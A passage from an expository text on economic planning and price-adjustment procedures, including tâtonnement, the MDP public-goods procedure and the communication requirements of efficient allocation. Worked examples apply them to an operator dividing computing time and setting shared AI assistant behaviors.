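If each price changes continuously, at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good, then neither p₁² + p₂² + p₃² nor p₁p₂p₃ ever changes. When all three prices are 1, the sum of squares is 3 and the product is 1. If the prices start at 1.4, 1 and 0.2 instead, the sum of squares is still 3, but the product is 0.28. Because the product stays at 0.28, the prices can never reach 1, 1 and 1, and they circle around that point forever. The most expensive good is first computing time, then storage, then bandwidth, then computing time again.

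A real procedure moves in steps, and Goktas, Chura and colleagues (2025) note in *Tractable General Equilibrium* that the prices then spiral farther and farther from equilibrium. Each step follows a straight line off the circle and lands slightly outside it, so smaller steps only slow the spiral. The designer would see high prices pass from one resource to the next while the shortages never go away.

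Scarf found the same instability with less extreme preferences and thought it was relatively common. The price rule was known to be stable in a few cases, such as when there are only two goods, or when raising the price of any good increases demand for all the others. Chloe and Ben were dividing two goods, time and money, so prices were bound to settle if the steps were small enough. An operator who prices several resources that people need in combination has no guarantee that prices will settle.

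One remedy is to collect more information. If the center knows how the demand for each good responds to each price, it can adjust all the prices together by a version of Newton's method, which converges in Scarf's economy. But with 20 resources, the center has to measure 20 excess demands and 400 responses. *Effective Price Mechanisms* (Simon and Saari, 1978) proved that a generally convergent rule needs nearly this much information. *Iterative Price Mechanisms* (Saari, 1985) proved that any step-by-step rule that uses a finite amount of information about total demand fails in some economy, even with only two goods. Since no such rule always works, a designer can only look for one that suits the preferences people are likely to have.

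Goktas and colleagues found a less demanding remedy for Scarf's economy. The center takes a trial step and asks people what they would want at the trial prices. It then returns to the earlier prices and adjusts them using the new answers, which corrects the outward drift. This is the first step-by-step rule known to converge in Scarf's economy while setting each price from information about that good alone. It also converged in simulated economies with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods.

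The drawback is that each change in prices takes two rounds of questions. The guarantee also requires demand to respond smoothly enough along the path the prices take, which is hard to check in advance. In their experiments, Goktas and colleagues first searched for a suitable step size. With real users, that search would use up the rounds the operator was trying to save.

Price adjustment can also fail when the center divides chores. Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues (2025), in *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores*, constructed markets in which the plain price rule moves away from equilibrium at any step size, because total pay keeps growing. They keep total pay constant by subtracting the average excess demand from each chore's excess demand. They proved that this revised rule converges if people dislike lopsided workloads at least as much as balanced ones and if doubling a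 workload doubles its burden. But there may be several equilibria, and the starting prices can determine which one the procedure reaches.

In an example based on theirs, Ana and Ben must each earn $1 by reviewing a batch of medical answers and a batch of legal ones. Ana finds the legal work twice as unpleasant as the medical work, and Ben finds the reverse. If each batch pays $1, Ana can do the medical batch and Ben the legal one. But suppose the pay starts at $1.25 for the medical batch and $0.75 for the legal one. Ana needs to do only four-fifths of the medical batch, while Ben wants a third more legal work than there is. So the center raises the medical pay and cuts the legal pay, which makes both imbalances worse at first. The pay settles at about $1.33 and $0.67, with Ben doing all the legal work and a quarter of the medical work. If the starting pay had been reversed, Ana would have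 done the extra work.

### When people want all or nothing

All three designs can fail when preferences are not convex. Suppose Chloe now needs 8 hours to train a model worth $40 to her. Fewer hours are useless to her, and extra hours add nothing. Ben still wants 8 − p hours. The best plan gives Chloe 8 hours and Ben 2, for a total value of $54.

No price leads to this plan. At $5 or less, Chloe can buy 8 hours and Ben wants at least 3, so their requests total at least 11 hours, which is too many. Above $5, Chloe wants none and Ben wants fewer than 3. A small price change around $5 would therefore make total requests jump between about 3 and 11 hours. Heal describes the same problem for a firm with increasing returns, whose demand for labor jumps from zero to a large amount when the wage falls below a certain level.

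A center that sends shares does no better if it starts by giving each person 5 hours. A few more minutes are worth nothing to Chloe, so the center keeps moving time to Ben until he has 8 hours and wants no more. The plan is then worth $32, and no small change would improve it. Even if the center started from the best plan, it would take time from Chloe unless it also asked how much value she would lose with slightly less.

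A center that remembers answers makes a different mistake. Chloe has said that 8 hours are worth $40 to her, so it assumes that 7 hours are worth $35. It could therefore settle on 7 hours for Chloe and 3 for Ben, which it would value at $54.50. But Chloe can't finish her training run in 7 hours, so the plan would be worth only the $19.50 that Ben gets from his time. The operator would at least find out when Chloe complained, whereas the center that sends shares settles on the $32 plan, and nobody may notice that a better one exists.

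A large operator has some protection against this. If thousands of users have projects of different sizes and values, they drop out at different prices, so total demand changes fairly smoothly even though each person's demand jumps. The problem is most serious when a few users want a large part of what is available.

In 1971, Heal proposed a remedy that combines prices and quantities and requires units only to improve their position in each round, not to find their best choice. According to Albert and Hahnel, its plans are always feasible and never get worse, and it reaches a local optimum even with increasing returns. For Chloe and Ben, that local optimum could still be the $32 plan. Masahiko Aoki studied another remedy, for cases in which fixing one input makes the problem convex. The center can then assign that input directly and use prices for the rest. An operator could similarly decide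 who gets to run a training job and sell the remaining hours.

The procedure in *A Quantity-Quantity Algorithm for Planning under Increasing Returns to Scale* (Cremer 1977) gets a stronger result by asking firms for more information. The center proposes quotas, and the firms answer with complete production programs that they could carry out. The procedure converges to the best overall plan, with or without increasing returns. Heal notes that it requires a great deal of communication, and concludes that good results under increasing returns always require more information than a competitive market exchanges. In the computing-time example, the operator would have to ask Chloe about whole shares, such as what 8 hours would be worth to her, as well as about small changes.

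### Letting a learned model choose the next question

Governments face the same difficulties when they auction radio spectrum. A company may want licenses only in combination, and the number of possible packages doubles with each additional license. A common format, the combinatorial clock auction, raises the price of every license for which demand exceeds supply, and then takes bids on whole packages. This can be slow; Canada's 2014 auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days, according to Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero's *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

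Researchers have shortened these auctions by training a model of each bidder. In *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023), the center trains these models on the packages that bidders chose at earlier prices, then posts the prices that the models predict are most likely to clear the market. Malinvaud's center likewise built a model of each firm from its past answers, but a neural network can also represent a bidder like Chloe, for whom 7 hours are worth nothing and 8 are worth $40.

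Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, proved that in some auctions no number of questions about prices can secure much more than half the achievable value, even if bidders also report what the packages they requested are worth. Their auction therefore asks 40 questions about prices and then up to 60 about the value of particular packages. In simulations of the Canadian auction, it lost 4.8% of the achievable value, compared with 6.9% for the version that asks only about prices and 7.5% for the ordinary clock auction. Across four kinds of simulated auction, it needed 26% to 58% fewer questions to surpass the final results of earlier learning-based auctions.

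Switching from asking bidders which package they want at given prices to asking what a package is worth can temporarily reduce efficiency. A bidder who requests a package at a given price reveals only that it is worth at least that much. If the center then learns the exact value of another package, that package can look better only because the center knows more about it. In the Canadian simulation, this reduced efficiency by 7.3 percentage points, and it took 20 more questions to recover. Soumalias and colleagues prevented the drop by first asking each bidder for the value of the package they would receive under the current plan.

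Paul Tosta and colleagues studied whether the center should always post the prices most likely to end the auction immediately. They give an example with one item and two bidders, whose values are $2 and $1 with probability 25%, $4 and $3 with probability 35%, or $6 and $5 with probability 40%. The auction ends when the price lies between the two values. A center that always posts the price most likely to end the auction tries $5, then $3, then $1, and needs 1.85 rounds on average. Their system, FastCombo, learned to start at about $3.50. If both bidders want the item at that price, their values must be $6 and $5, and if neither does, they must be $2 and $1. The second price therefore always works, and the average falls to 1.65 rounds. The difference is much larger in another example, with 1,000 possible pairs of values, where trying the most likely case first takes 334 rounds on average,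 while a center that asks more informative questions never needs more than 10.

On a standard set of simulated auctions with ten bidders and twelve items, the reduction in rounds came mostly from modeling the bidders at all. In the auctions that every method cleared, a rule based on excess demand took 16 to 30 rounds on average, depending on the type of auction, even with its step size chosen in hindsight. FastCombo took 4.6 to 8.0 rounds. An older method, which keeps a probability estimate of each bidder's values, took 3.3 to 4.9 and was faster than FastCombo in three of the four types. FastCombo's main advantage is that it needs 300 to 900 times less computation to choose its prices. An operator with impatient users would probably prefer the older method, since another round of questions would burden them more than the extra computing time.

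These bidders were simpler than real people because each wanted a single package, which the center knew from the start, and answered every question honestly. Even so, in one type of auction, item prices that would clear the market existed in only 72% of cases. A center that learns from every answer also gives people a reason to think about how their answers will influence it. Soumalias and colleagues acknowledge that bidders in their auction could sometimes gain by misstating what a package is worth to them.

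## Adjusting one shared behavior from marginal reports

Posting a price doesn't work for a shared behavior, because people who face the same price want different amounts but must all have the same amount. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share an assistant and must decide how many times, on average, it checks an answer before giving it. At an average of x checks, Ana values a small increase at 6 − x dollars a month per check, Ben at 5 − x and Chloe at 4 − x. Each check costs $6 a month. If they split this equally, each pays $2 per check, and Ana wants 4 checks, Ben 3 and Chloe 2.

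The operator can instead propose a level and ask each person for a marginal report, meaning what a little more would be worth to them at that level. The best-known procedure of this kind is the MDP procedure, named after Malinvaud, Jacques Drèze and Dominique de la Vallée Poussin. According to Sato (2009), in *Locally Strategy Proof Planning Procedures as Algorithms and Game Forms*, Malinvaud and the other two presented it independently at the same meeting in Brussels in 1969. Most economists then thought that free riding was inevitable with public goods. Malinvaud (1971), in *A Planning Approach to the Public Good Problem*, judged such procedures by whether they converge to an optimum, treat people equitably and encourage honest reports. When everyone is honest, the MDP procedure does very well on convergence, but how equitable it is depends on choices somebody makes before it starts.

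### Samuelson's condition

The American economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 what the best level of a public good must satisfy:

π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ = γ,

where πᵢ is person i's marginal value and γ is the marginal cost. If the values added up to more than γ, people could pay for a little more and have money left over to share. If they added up to less, people could cut back and share the savings. With computing time, each person's own marginal value should equal the price, but the values of a shared behavior add up because every check serves all three people at once.

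In the example, the condition is (6 − x) + (5 − x) + (4 − x) = 6, so the best level is 3. At that level, a little more checking is worth $3 per check to Ana, $2 to Ben and $1 to Chloe.

A refusal policy may cost nothing to provide, in which case γ is zero and the condition requires that the benefit of slightly stricter refusals to some users equal the harm to others. If the policy also affects people outside the group, the operator could include that effect in γ, but it would have to make its own estimate because those people send no reports.

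### How the procedure works

The center raises the level at a speed equal to the gap between the total of the reports and the marginal cost:

dx/dt = Σψᵢ − γ,

where ψᵢ is person i's report. If the gap is negative, the level falls. Meanwhile, person i's money changes at the rate

−ψᵢ(dx/dt) + δᵢ(dx/dt)².

Under the first term, people pay what they say the increase is worth to them, or receive compensation at that rate if the level falls. While the level is rising, these payments exceed the cost of the increase. The excess, which economists call the surplus, equals the gap multiplied by the speed, or (dx/dt)². Under the second term, person i receives a fraction δᵢ of the surplus. The center fixes these fractions in advance, and they add up to one.

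At x = 0, the reports total $15 and the gap is 9. With equal surplus shares, the money flows at these rates:

| | Report | Value of the increase | Share of surplus | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $6 | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| Ben | $5 | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| Chloe | $4 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| Total | $15 | 135 | 81 | 54 |

The payments exactly cover the cost of 9 × $6 = $54, and each person gains at a rate of $27. These rates fall as the gap closes. When the level reaches 3, Ana is paying $9 a month, Ben $6 and Chloe $3, which covers the $18 bill. Each is $4.50 a month better off than with no checking.

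### Why it converges

An honest person pays what the increase is worth to them and receives part of the surplus. Their net gain, measured in money, is δᵢ(dx/dt)². A square is never negative, so nobody loses, whether the level is rising or falling.

The convergence proof builds on this. The sum of everyone's utility never falls, and it can't rise forever because resources are limited, so it must level off. Wherever the gap is not zero, the sum rises at a definite rate, so the plan can settle only where Samuelson's condition holds. If preferences are strictly convex and marginal cost never falls as the level rises, every such plan is Pareto efficient. The procedure also can't keep moving back and forth between two of these plans. Both would have to give each person the same utility, and a mixture of the two would then be better for someone and worse for nobody, so neither would be efficient.

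Laffont and Maskin (1983), in *A Characterization of Strongly Locally Incentive Compatible Planning Procedures with Public Goods*, use the same argument for related procedures with two people. The argument also requires that values change smoothly and that nobody runs out of money. Sato notes that the center must know the marginal cost exactly. This is less of a problem here than in a national economy, because an operator can measure how much computing time a check takes.

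The procedure also has built-in weights on different people's gains. d'Aspremont and Tulkens showed in *Commodity exchanges as gradient processes* that the version in which people exchange private goods always moves in the direction that raises a weighted sum of utilities fastest. Each person's weight is one divided by the utility they would get from another dollar. If Chloe is rich and a dollar means little to her, her utility gets a large weight. The procedure guarantees that Ana won't end up worse off than she started, but it doesn't give her equal influence over the direction of change.

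### Who sets the surplus shares

Paul Champsaur, a French economist, proved in 1976 that the MDP procedure is neutral, meaning that the center can reach any efficient plan that leaves nobody worse off than at the start by choosing the surplus shares. For example, if Ana gets the whole surplus, she pays nothing for the three checks, while Ben pays $10.50 and Chloe pays $7.50, which is what the checks are worth to them. The level is still 3 because the value of a check in this example doesn't depend on how much money a person has. If it did, the shares would affect the level too.

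Neutrality gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the shares. Tulkens and Zamir (1979), in *Surplus-Sharing Local Games in Dynamic Exchange Processes*, point out that once people agree on fixed shares, the outcome is settled and a computer only has to solve the equations. Sato adds that the center can steer the plan but can't choose the outcome in advance, since it doesn't know people's preferences. That limit would be weaker for an AI company that could predict its users' answers from their past conversations.

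Tulkens and Zamir proposed recalculating the shares of the surplus at every point from what each group of people could achieve without the others. They worked this out only for private goods. Suppose three people are dividing computing time and value a little more of it at $7, $4 and $1 an hour. The average is $4, so time moves from the third person to the first, and the surplus grows at a rate of 3² + 0² + 3² = 18. One rule gives each person the square of their distance from the average, which is 9, 0 and 9. No group could do better on its own, but the middle person gets nothing. Another rule, the Shapley value, gives each person what they add, on average, to the groups they could join. The middle person gets 1.5 and the others get 8.25 each. The other two would then prefer to trade without the middle person, since they could produce the full 18 between them. The procedure converges under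 either rule, so a designer has to choose between them on grounds of fairness or stability.

The starting plan matters as much as the shares. Suppose the assistant already makes 5 checks, and each person pays $10 a month toward the $30 bill. The procedure cuts the number of checks to 3, which saves $12 a month. With equal surplus shares, Ana gets $6 of the savings, Ben $4 and Chloe $2, so they pay $4, $6 and $8. They paid $9, $6 and $3 for the same 3 checks when the procedure started from zero. Chloe is better off than under the old plan, but she would have preferred no checking and no bill, because she pays $8 for checks worth $7.50 to her.

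Green and Laffont (1978) argue in *An Incentive Compatible Planning Procedure for Public Good Production* that a guarantee against losses is much less appealing when the starting point is unfair. An AI system's starting point is usually whatever the company has already released, so a user whom the current behavior treats badly can bargain only for improvements on it.

### Moving in rounds

The equations describe continuous change, but people answer questions one round at a time. Malinvaud acknowledged that the continuous version avoids the difficult question of how fast to adjust. In rounds, the center multiplies the gap by a step size α and adds the result to the level:

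xₛ₊₁ = xₛ + α(Σψᵢ − γ).

With α at 0.2, the level goes from 0 to 1.8, then 2.52, then 2.81. The gap is 9 − 3x, so each round multiplies the remaining distance to 3 by 1 − 3α, or 0.4. With α at one third, the level would reach 3 in one round. With α above two thirds, each overshoot would be larger than the last. At 0.7, the level jumps from 0 to 6.3, and the next change would take it below zero. The assistant can't make fewer than zero checks, so the level returns to 0 and keeps alternating between 0 and 6.3.

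As with prices, a larger group requires smaller steps. If n people each have a marginal value that falls by $1 with each check, the limit on the step size is 2/n. The center can keep the limit at 2 by using the average report and the cost per person instead of the totals.

Moving in rounds also weakens the guarantee that nobody loses. Ana reports what the next bit of checking is worth to her, and the center charges her that rate for the whole step, even though each further bit is worth less to her. If the level rises by Δ, she overpays by Δ²/2. Her share of the surplus is δΔ²/α, so she comes out ahead only if α is less than 2δ. With equal shares, any step size α below two thirds is safe. But with α at 0.2, anyone whose surplus share is below 10% loses money in every round. An operator who wants to give some people very small shares must therefore take very small steps.

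*Stability Theorems with Economic Applications* (Henry, Dreze and Champsaur, 1977) covers procedures that move in rounds as well as continuous ones. As Sato describes their solution, the center keeps the same step size while it makes progress and halves it when it doesn't. Suppose the operator starts at zero checks with a step of 1. It tries 9 checks, where the gap is −18, twice as large as before and in the opposite direction. It returns to zero, halves the step, and then moves to 4.5, 2.25 and 3.38, improving each time. The failed trial uses one round of questions, but the operator doesn't need to know in advance how quickly people's values fall.

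Another solution is to shrink the step on a fixed schedule. *An Efficient Tâtonnement Process for the Public Good Problem* (Kakhbod, Koo and Teneketzis, 2011) does this in a related algorithm, with steps such as r, r/2, r/3 and so on. The sum of these steps is infinite, so the procedure can cover any distance, but the sum of their squares is finite, which limits the overshoots. In the checking example, a step of 0.8 is too large if kept constant, but when the schedule starts at 0.8, the level goes to 7.2, 2.16, 2.83 and 2.93. The drawback is that later steps become small even when the plan still has far to go.

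### When to stop

Van Essen and Walker (2015), in *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods*, argue that a mechanism won't always be in equilibrium, so designers should also judge it by what it does before it gets there. Like the rule that sends shares, the MDP procedure has a feasible plan ready after every round. With α at 0.2, most of the benefit comes early:

| Changes made | Checks | Gap | Total gain per month | Share of maximum |
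|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $9.00 | $0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.80 | $3.60 | $11.34 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.52 | $1.44 | $13.15 | 97% |
| 3 | 2.81 | $0.58 | $13.44 | 99.6% |

The operator can't see the last two columns, but it can estimate how much is left to gain. The first change narrowed the gap by $5.40 over 1.8 checks, or $3 per check. At that rate, the remaining $3.60 will close after another 1.2 checks, and the possible gain is half of 1.2 × $3.60, or $2.16 a month. In this simple case, the operator could go straight to 3 checks. Real values won't follow straight lines, so the estimate will be rough, but it can help the operator decide whether to ask again.

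Suppose each person values the effort of answering a round of questions at 10 cents. At 2.52 checks, another change would add 29 cents a month for the group, slightly less than the 30 cents of effort. The operator should stop if the plan will last only a month, but two more changes are worth making if it will last a year. Such estimates have to come from the answers themselves because, as Sato notes, economists know little about how fast these procedures converge, especially when they move in rounds.

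### Whether AI behavior fits the model

An assistant has many shared settings, and the procedure can adjust them together by applying the same rule to each. In continuous time, the convergence argument still holds, since each person's gain is their share of a sum of squares. The argument requires that nobody loses along the way. Green and Laffont's own procedure lacks that guarantee, and for several public goods they could prove convergence only when the value people place on the goods doesn't depend on how much money they have.

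Adjusting several settings at once in each round can keep them from converging if they affect each other. Suppose the operator also has to decide how many sources the assistant cites. Sources have the same costs and values as checks, but each source makes a check worth $2 less to the group, and each check does the same to a source. With x checks and z sources, the gap for checks is 9 − 3x − 2z, and the best plan has 1.8 of each. With a step of 0.5, either setting would converge if the other stayed fixed. But if the operator changes both at once, both jump to 4.5, fall back to zero, and repeat forever. If the operator changes them in turn, both are at 1.69 after four turns each. According to Sato, the 1977 procedure changes only one public good per round. That avoids this problem but would be slow for an assistant with dozens of settings.

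Like the procedures for dividing computing time, this one can get stuck when people value only a large change. If the assistant could find errors only by comparing two checks, then starting from no checking, everyone would truthfully report that a little more is worth nothing, and the procedure would stop there. Changes to a model's written instructions are likely to have similarly sudden effects, because a new sentence may do nothing until its wording is strong enough to change many answers at once.

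Some people will want less of a behavior, whatever its level. Suppose the delay from each check costs a fourth user, Dan, the equivalent of $2 a month. If he can report −$2, the procedure stops at 2.33 checks and pays him $6.71 a month, which is $2.04 more than the delay costs him. But Sato's model assumes that a public good never hurts anyone, so it allows only reports of zero or more. Under that rule, the lowest Dan could report is zero. The level would rise to 3, and even with a quarter of the surplus he would end up about $2.60 a month worse off. An operator should therefore allow negative reports for any behavior that some people might dislike, although this also lets people who don't mind the delay claim compensation for it.

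The hardest assumption to meet may be that people can state a marginal value at all. Ana may be sure she wants more checking without knowing whether it is worth $2 or $5 to her. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel and matter little to the average in a large group, but shared mistakes don't cancel. If all three people overstate their values by $1, the level settles at 4 instead of 3, and the group's total gain falls from $13.50 to $12. Green and Laffont thought that asking about one small change at a time was a good way to get accurate answers, and people have to give values only for the levels the procedure reaches. But they did not test this on real people, and a user who has never noticed the assistant's checking would struggle to answer even one such question.

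In the algorithm by Kakhbod and colleagues, the center sends each person their own set of prices, and people instead report the level they would want and the amount they would contribute. The center adjusts the prices until everyone names the same level. As with computing time, naming a level may be easier than putting a value on a small increase. But the operator can't easily stop early, because there is no common level to carry out until the answers agree. The center must also decide in advance how much weight each person's utility gets, and the model assumes that everyone prefers more of the public good, which leaves out people like Dan. The algorithm uses a separate price for the disagreement between each pair of people, so the number of these prices grows from 3 for three people to 499,500 for a thousand.

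## Counting how much each person must say

An algorithm that needs 499,500 prices for a thousand people may be wasteful, or the problem itself may require a lot of communication. To find out which, economists and computer scientists assume that everyone is honest and work out the least that people must say before a center can be sure of a good plan.

Segal begins with one object and two people. Suppose an hour of computing time is free tonight, and Ana and Ben each value it at $0, $1, $2 or $3. It should go to whoever values it more, and if they tie, either can have it. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so stating one of four values takes two bits. Segal compares four procedures:

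| Procedure | What people say | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full revelation | Ana and Ben both state their values | 4 |
| One-sided revelation | Ana states her value, then Ben says who gets the hour | 3 |
| Ascending auction | The price rises from $0, and Ben and Ana take turns saying "stop" or "raise" | 1 to 3 |
| Bisection | Ana says "low" ($0 or $1) or "high" ($2 or $3), then Ben says who gets the hour | 2 |

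In bisection, if Ana says "low", Ben takes the hour unless it is worth nothing to him. If she says "high", he takes it only if it is worth $3 to him. The hour always goes to the right person, although Ana never states her exact value.

No procedure can guarantee this with fewer than two bits. Suppose the center heard the same answers whether both people valued the hour at $1 or both valued it at $2. Each person answers from their own value alone, so Ana would give the same answers at either value, and so would Ben. The center would then also hear those answers when Ana's value is $1 and Ben's is $2, and when the values are reversed, so it would choose the wrong person in one of those cases. The same argument applies to any two of the four possible ties, so each tie needs a different set of answers, and a single bit allows only two.

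### Finding a plan and verifying one

Now suppose someone already knows both values and only has to convince an outsider. They announce that Ben gets the hour and the price is $1. Ben accepts if the hour is worth at least $1 to him, and Ana accepts if it is worth at most $1 to her. If both accept, the outsider knows the plan is right without learning either value exactly.

Verifying a plan never takes more communication than finding one. Given any procedure that finds a good plan, someone who already knew everything could read out the answers it would have collected and ask people to confirm their own. Segal therefore uses the communication needed to verify a plan as a lower bound on the communication needed to find one, which is much harder to calculate directly.

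Finding a plan can take far more communication than verifying one. In the example of the answer-checking assistant, one round of marginal reports is enough to verify that 3 checks is the best level, but the operator needed several rounds to get close to it. A center could always try every possible message until everyone accepted one, but there are more than a billion possible 30-bit messages. Segal notes that for some problems the gap between finding and verifying really is exponential.

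Other problems require little communication. Suppose 100 firms each want a team and 100 workers each want one job. A matching is stable if no firm and group of workers would rather leave their current partners for each other. Verifying that a matching is stable can take at least 9,702 bits. If firms regard workers as substitutes, a procedure in which one side makes offers and the other accepts or rejects them finds a stable matching with at most about 400,000 bits. Even one firm would need far more bits than that to report a ranking of all 2¹⁰⁰ possible teams.

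### Why prices need so few numbers

If a value can be any amount, no fixed number of bits can describe it exactly, so economists count how many numbers a message must contain. The message space is the set of messages a procedure can use, and its dimension is how many numbers are needed to confirm that a plan is right. For Ana and Ben's hour, the dimension is one, because a single price is enough once the center has said who gets the hour.

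The count needs a rule against packing two numbers into one, which a person could do by alternating their digits. For example, 0.499 and 0.999 would become 0.499999. But 0.500000 stands for 0.500 and 0.000, so an error of one millionth would change the second number from nearly one to zero. The older theorems exclude such codes by requiring messages to vary continuously with preferences. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, instead treat two messages as close only if they mean nearly the same thing. With that definition, the count also predicts how many bits people need if they round their answers. Keeping the error to about 1% takes roughly 7 bits per number, and each further bit per number halves the error.

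Hurwicz (1977) and Mount and Reiter (1974) proved that no decentralized procedure can verify an efficient plan with fewer numbers than prices require, provided that people are exchanging private goods and have convex preferences. For n people and L goods, the minimum is

n(L − 1).

One good is the numeraire, so there are L − 1 prices. Each person's purchases add L − 1 numbers, because their budget determines how much of the last good they buy. The last person gets whatever the others leave, so we only need to count the purchases of n − 1 people. The total is (L − 1) + (n − 1)(L − 1), which equals n(L − 1).

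Chloe and Ben's division of ten hours of computing time involved two people and two goods, time and money. Two numbers are enough to confirm the best plan: the price of $5 and Chloe's 7 hours. The center can work out Ben's 3 hours and everyone's payments from these if it knows what each person owned at the start. A thousand people and five goods would require 4,000 numbers, or four per person, while a complete description of even one person's preferences could require infinitely many.

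If each person spends a fixed fraction of their income on each good, L − 1 numbers describe each person, because the fractions add up to one, and n(L − 1) numbers describe the whole group. Segal shows that two groups with different fractions never have the same equilibrium prices and purchases. The messages must therefore be able to vary in at least n(L − 1) independent ways.

Jordan (1982), in *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely*, added that competitive prices are the only way to reach this minimum if the procedure must also leave each person at least as well off as they started and satisfy certain regularity conditions. If the procedure could leave people worse off, the center could give everything to one person. That plan is efficient, because any change would hurt that person, and it requires no communication.

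A planning board can allocate resources with as little communication as a market. In *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation*, Chander (1983) studied a process based on Taylor's ideas for planning a socialist economy. He proved that any decentralized process with similar properties at its resting point needs a message space at least as large as this one's.

The theorems also assume that goods are divisible, that people care only about their own shares, and that they answer honestly. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that procedures generally need a larger message space when people answer strategically. Most importantly, the count covers only the numbers needed for verifying an equilibrium, not for finding it. Scarf's economy has three people and three goods, so six numbers are enough to verify its equilibrium,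 but under the ordinary price rule, prices circle around that equilibrium forever.

### Personal prices for shared behavior

A shared behavior needs a different price for each person. A plan is called a Lindahl equilibrium if everyone wants the same amount at their personal price. In the checking example, Ana's price is $3 per check, Ben's is $2 and Chloe's is $1, and at those prices each of them wants 3 checks.

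*On the informational size of message spaces for resource allocation processes* (F. Sato, 1981) derives the minimum size of the message space for economies with public goods. (A different Sato described the MDP procedure.) *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Lindahl Allocation Process* (Tian, 2001) shows that Lindahl prices achieve this minimum among smooth decentralized procedures whenever a Lindahl equilibrium exists. For one class of preferences and production costs, these prices are also the only way to achieve it while leaving nobody worse off.

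The count is easy when the center knows what a behavior costs and money is the only other good. Verifying the checking plan takes three numbers: the level, Ana's price and Ben's price. Chloe's price is the rest of the $6 cost. For n people and m shared behaviors, there are m levels and m(n − 1) personal prices, or nm numbers in total.

Shared behaviors require no more numbers than private goods do. A thousand people with 20 shared behaviors need 20,000 numbers, and so do a thousand people who trade 20 private goods for money. With private goods, only 20 of these numbers are prices, which the center can announce to everyone, and each person fills in their own quantities. With shared behaviors, 19,980 are prices, and each has to match what a little more of the behavior is worth to a particular person. Every new user therefore adds 20 prices for the center to find. The burden on each user stays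 the same, because they consider only the proposed levels and their own 20 prices.

By this standard, the algorithm with 499,500 prices is wasteful. A thousand numbers would be enough to verify the plan, although finding it could take many more.

### When the value of one thing depends on another

Nisan and Segal dropped the assumptions that goods are divisible and preferences are convex. They proved that any procedure that always finds the most valuable plan must still reveal supporting prices, at which each person would choose their part of the plan. These prices can differ between people, and a bundle can cost more or less than its items would separately. The result holds even if everyone is honest and nobody mentions a price.

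Bisection, for example, reveals a price even though nobody states one. If Ana says "low" and Ben takes the hour, the hour is worth at most $1 to her and at least $1 to him. A price of $1 therefore supports the plan. The other three possible sets of answers reveal prices of $0, $2 and $3.

The general proof constructs prices in a similar way. When a procedure stops, each person's answers are still compatible with a range of preferences. Each person's price for switching to an alternative plan is the most they could gain from the switch, given their answers. At these prices, nobody wants to switch. If the largest possible gains from an alternative added up to more than zero, the center could not be sure its own plan was best, because people answer independently and all those gains could occur together.

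*The Communication Requirements of Social Choice Rules and Supporting Budget Sets* (Segal, 2005) extends the result to cases without money and to other goals, such as stable matching and plans under which nobody envies anyone else. For these goals, any procedure must find a set of options for each person within which the plan is their favorite. Some ideas of fairness require more information. Suppose Ben should pay Ana half of what the hour is worth to him, so that they gain equally. From a price of $1, the center can tell that Ben should have the hour but not whether he owes her 50 cents or $1.50, so it has to ask for his exact value.

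Prices are a compact summary only if one price per item is enough. When people care about combinations, every bundle may need its own price, and L indivisible items form 2ᴸ − 1 bundles. Nisan and Segal proved that two people need all 2ᴸ − 1 prices, which is as much information as it takes to describe one person's complete preferences.

An example with two items shows why. Suppose Ana values a processor at $2, a block of memory at $3, and the pair at $6. Ben values the processor at $3, the memory at $4, and the pair at $6. All four ways of dividing the items are worth $6 in total. If Ana valued the processor alone at 10 cents more, the best division would give her the processor and Ben the memory. If she valued it at 10 cents less, any other division would be better than that one. The same is true of her other values, so the center has to learn all three exactly before it can be sure that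 any division is best. Whatever Ana's preferences are, Ben could have preferences that create such a tie.

The table shows how quickly this grows for two people. A center can always secure at least half the achievable value by giving everything to whoever values the whole set more. The third column gives the fewest bits any procedure would need to guarantee more than half of that value, and the last gives the time it would take to type them at 200 keystrokes a minute and 8 bits per keystroke.

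| Items | Prices needed for the best division | Bits needed to guarantee more than half the value | Typing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 252 | 9 seconds |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 155 million | 67 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 138 billion | 164 years |

The task is easy with ten items if an approximate answer is enough. But with 30 items and no restrictions on what people might prefer, even a modest improvement on giving everything to one person is infeasible.

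The center can need far less information if it knows something about the form of those preferences. If the items are substitutes, so that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another, 30 prices are enough for 30 items. Nisan and Segal also describe a procedure that finds the best division with a manageable number of answers, though they consider this condition very restrictive. Under a slightly weaker condition, that each item adds less value the more a person already has, finding the best division of 30 items still takes more than 155 million numbers. But the center can secure at least half the achievable value with only 60 numbers by handing out the items one at a time, each to the person who would gain more from it.

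Approximation helps most when the items are identical, as hours of computing time are. When some people have all-or-nothing needs, like Chloe with her 8-hour training run, finding the exact best division of a perfectly divisible resource can require communicating infinitely many numbers. If the operator divides the resource into equal blocks and lets people round their values, the operator can get within any fixed percentage of the best total value with far less communication. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks, so going from a thousand blocks to a million only about doubles the bits needed.

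### Policies made of many rules

A policy made of yes-or-no rules resembles a bundle, because the value of one rule can depend on the others. Suppose one rule lets an assistant recommend medication doses, and another makes it ask for the user's age first. Compared with having neither rule, Ana might value the dose rule alone at −$4, the age rule alone at −$1, and both together at $3. If the center starts with neither rule and proposes adding one at a time, Ana rejects each proposal. The center won't learn that she would welcome the combination unless it asks about both rules together.

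Segal calculated the minimum for n people who choose one of K shared plans and can compensate each other with money. It is

(n − 1)(K − 1)

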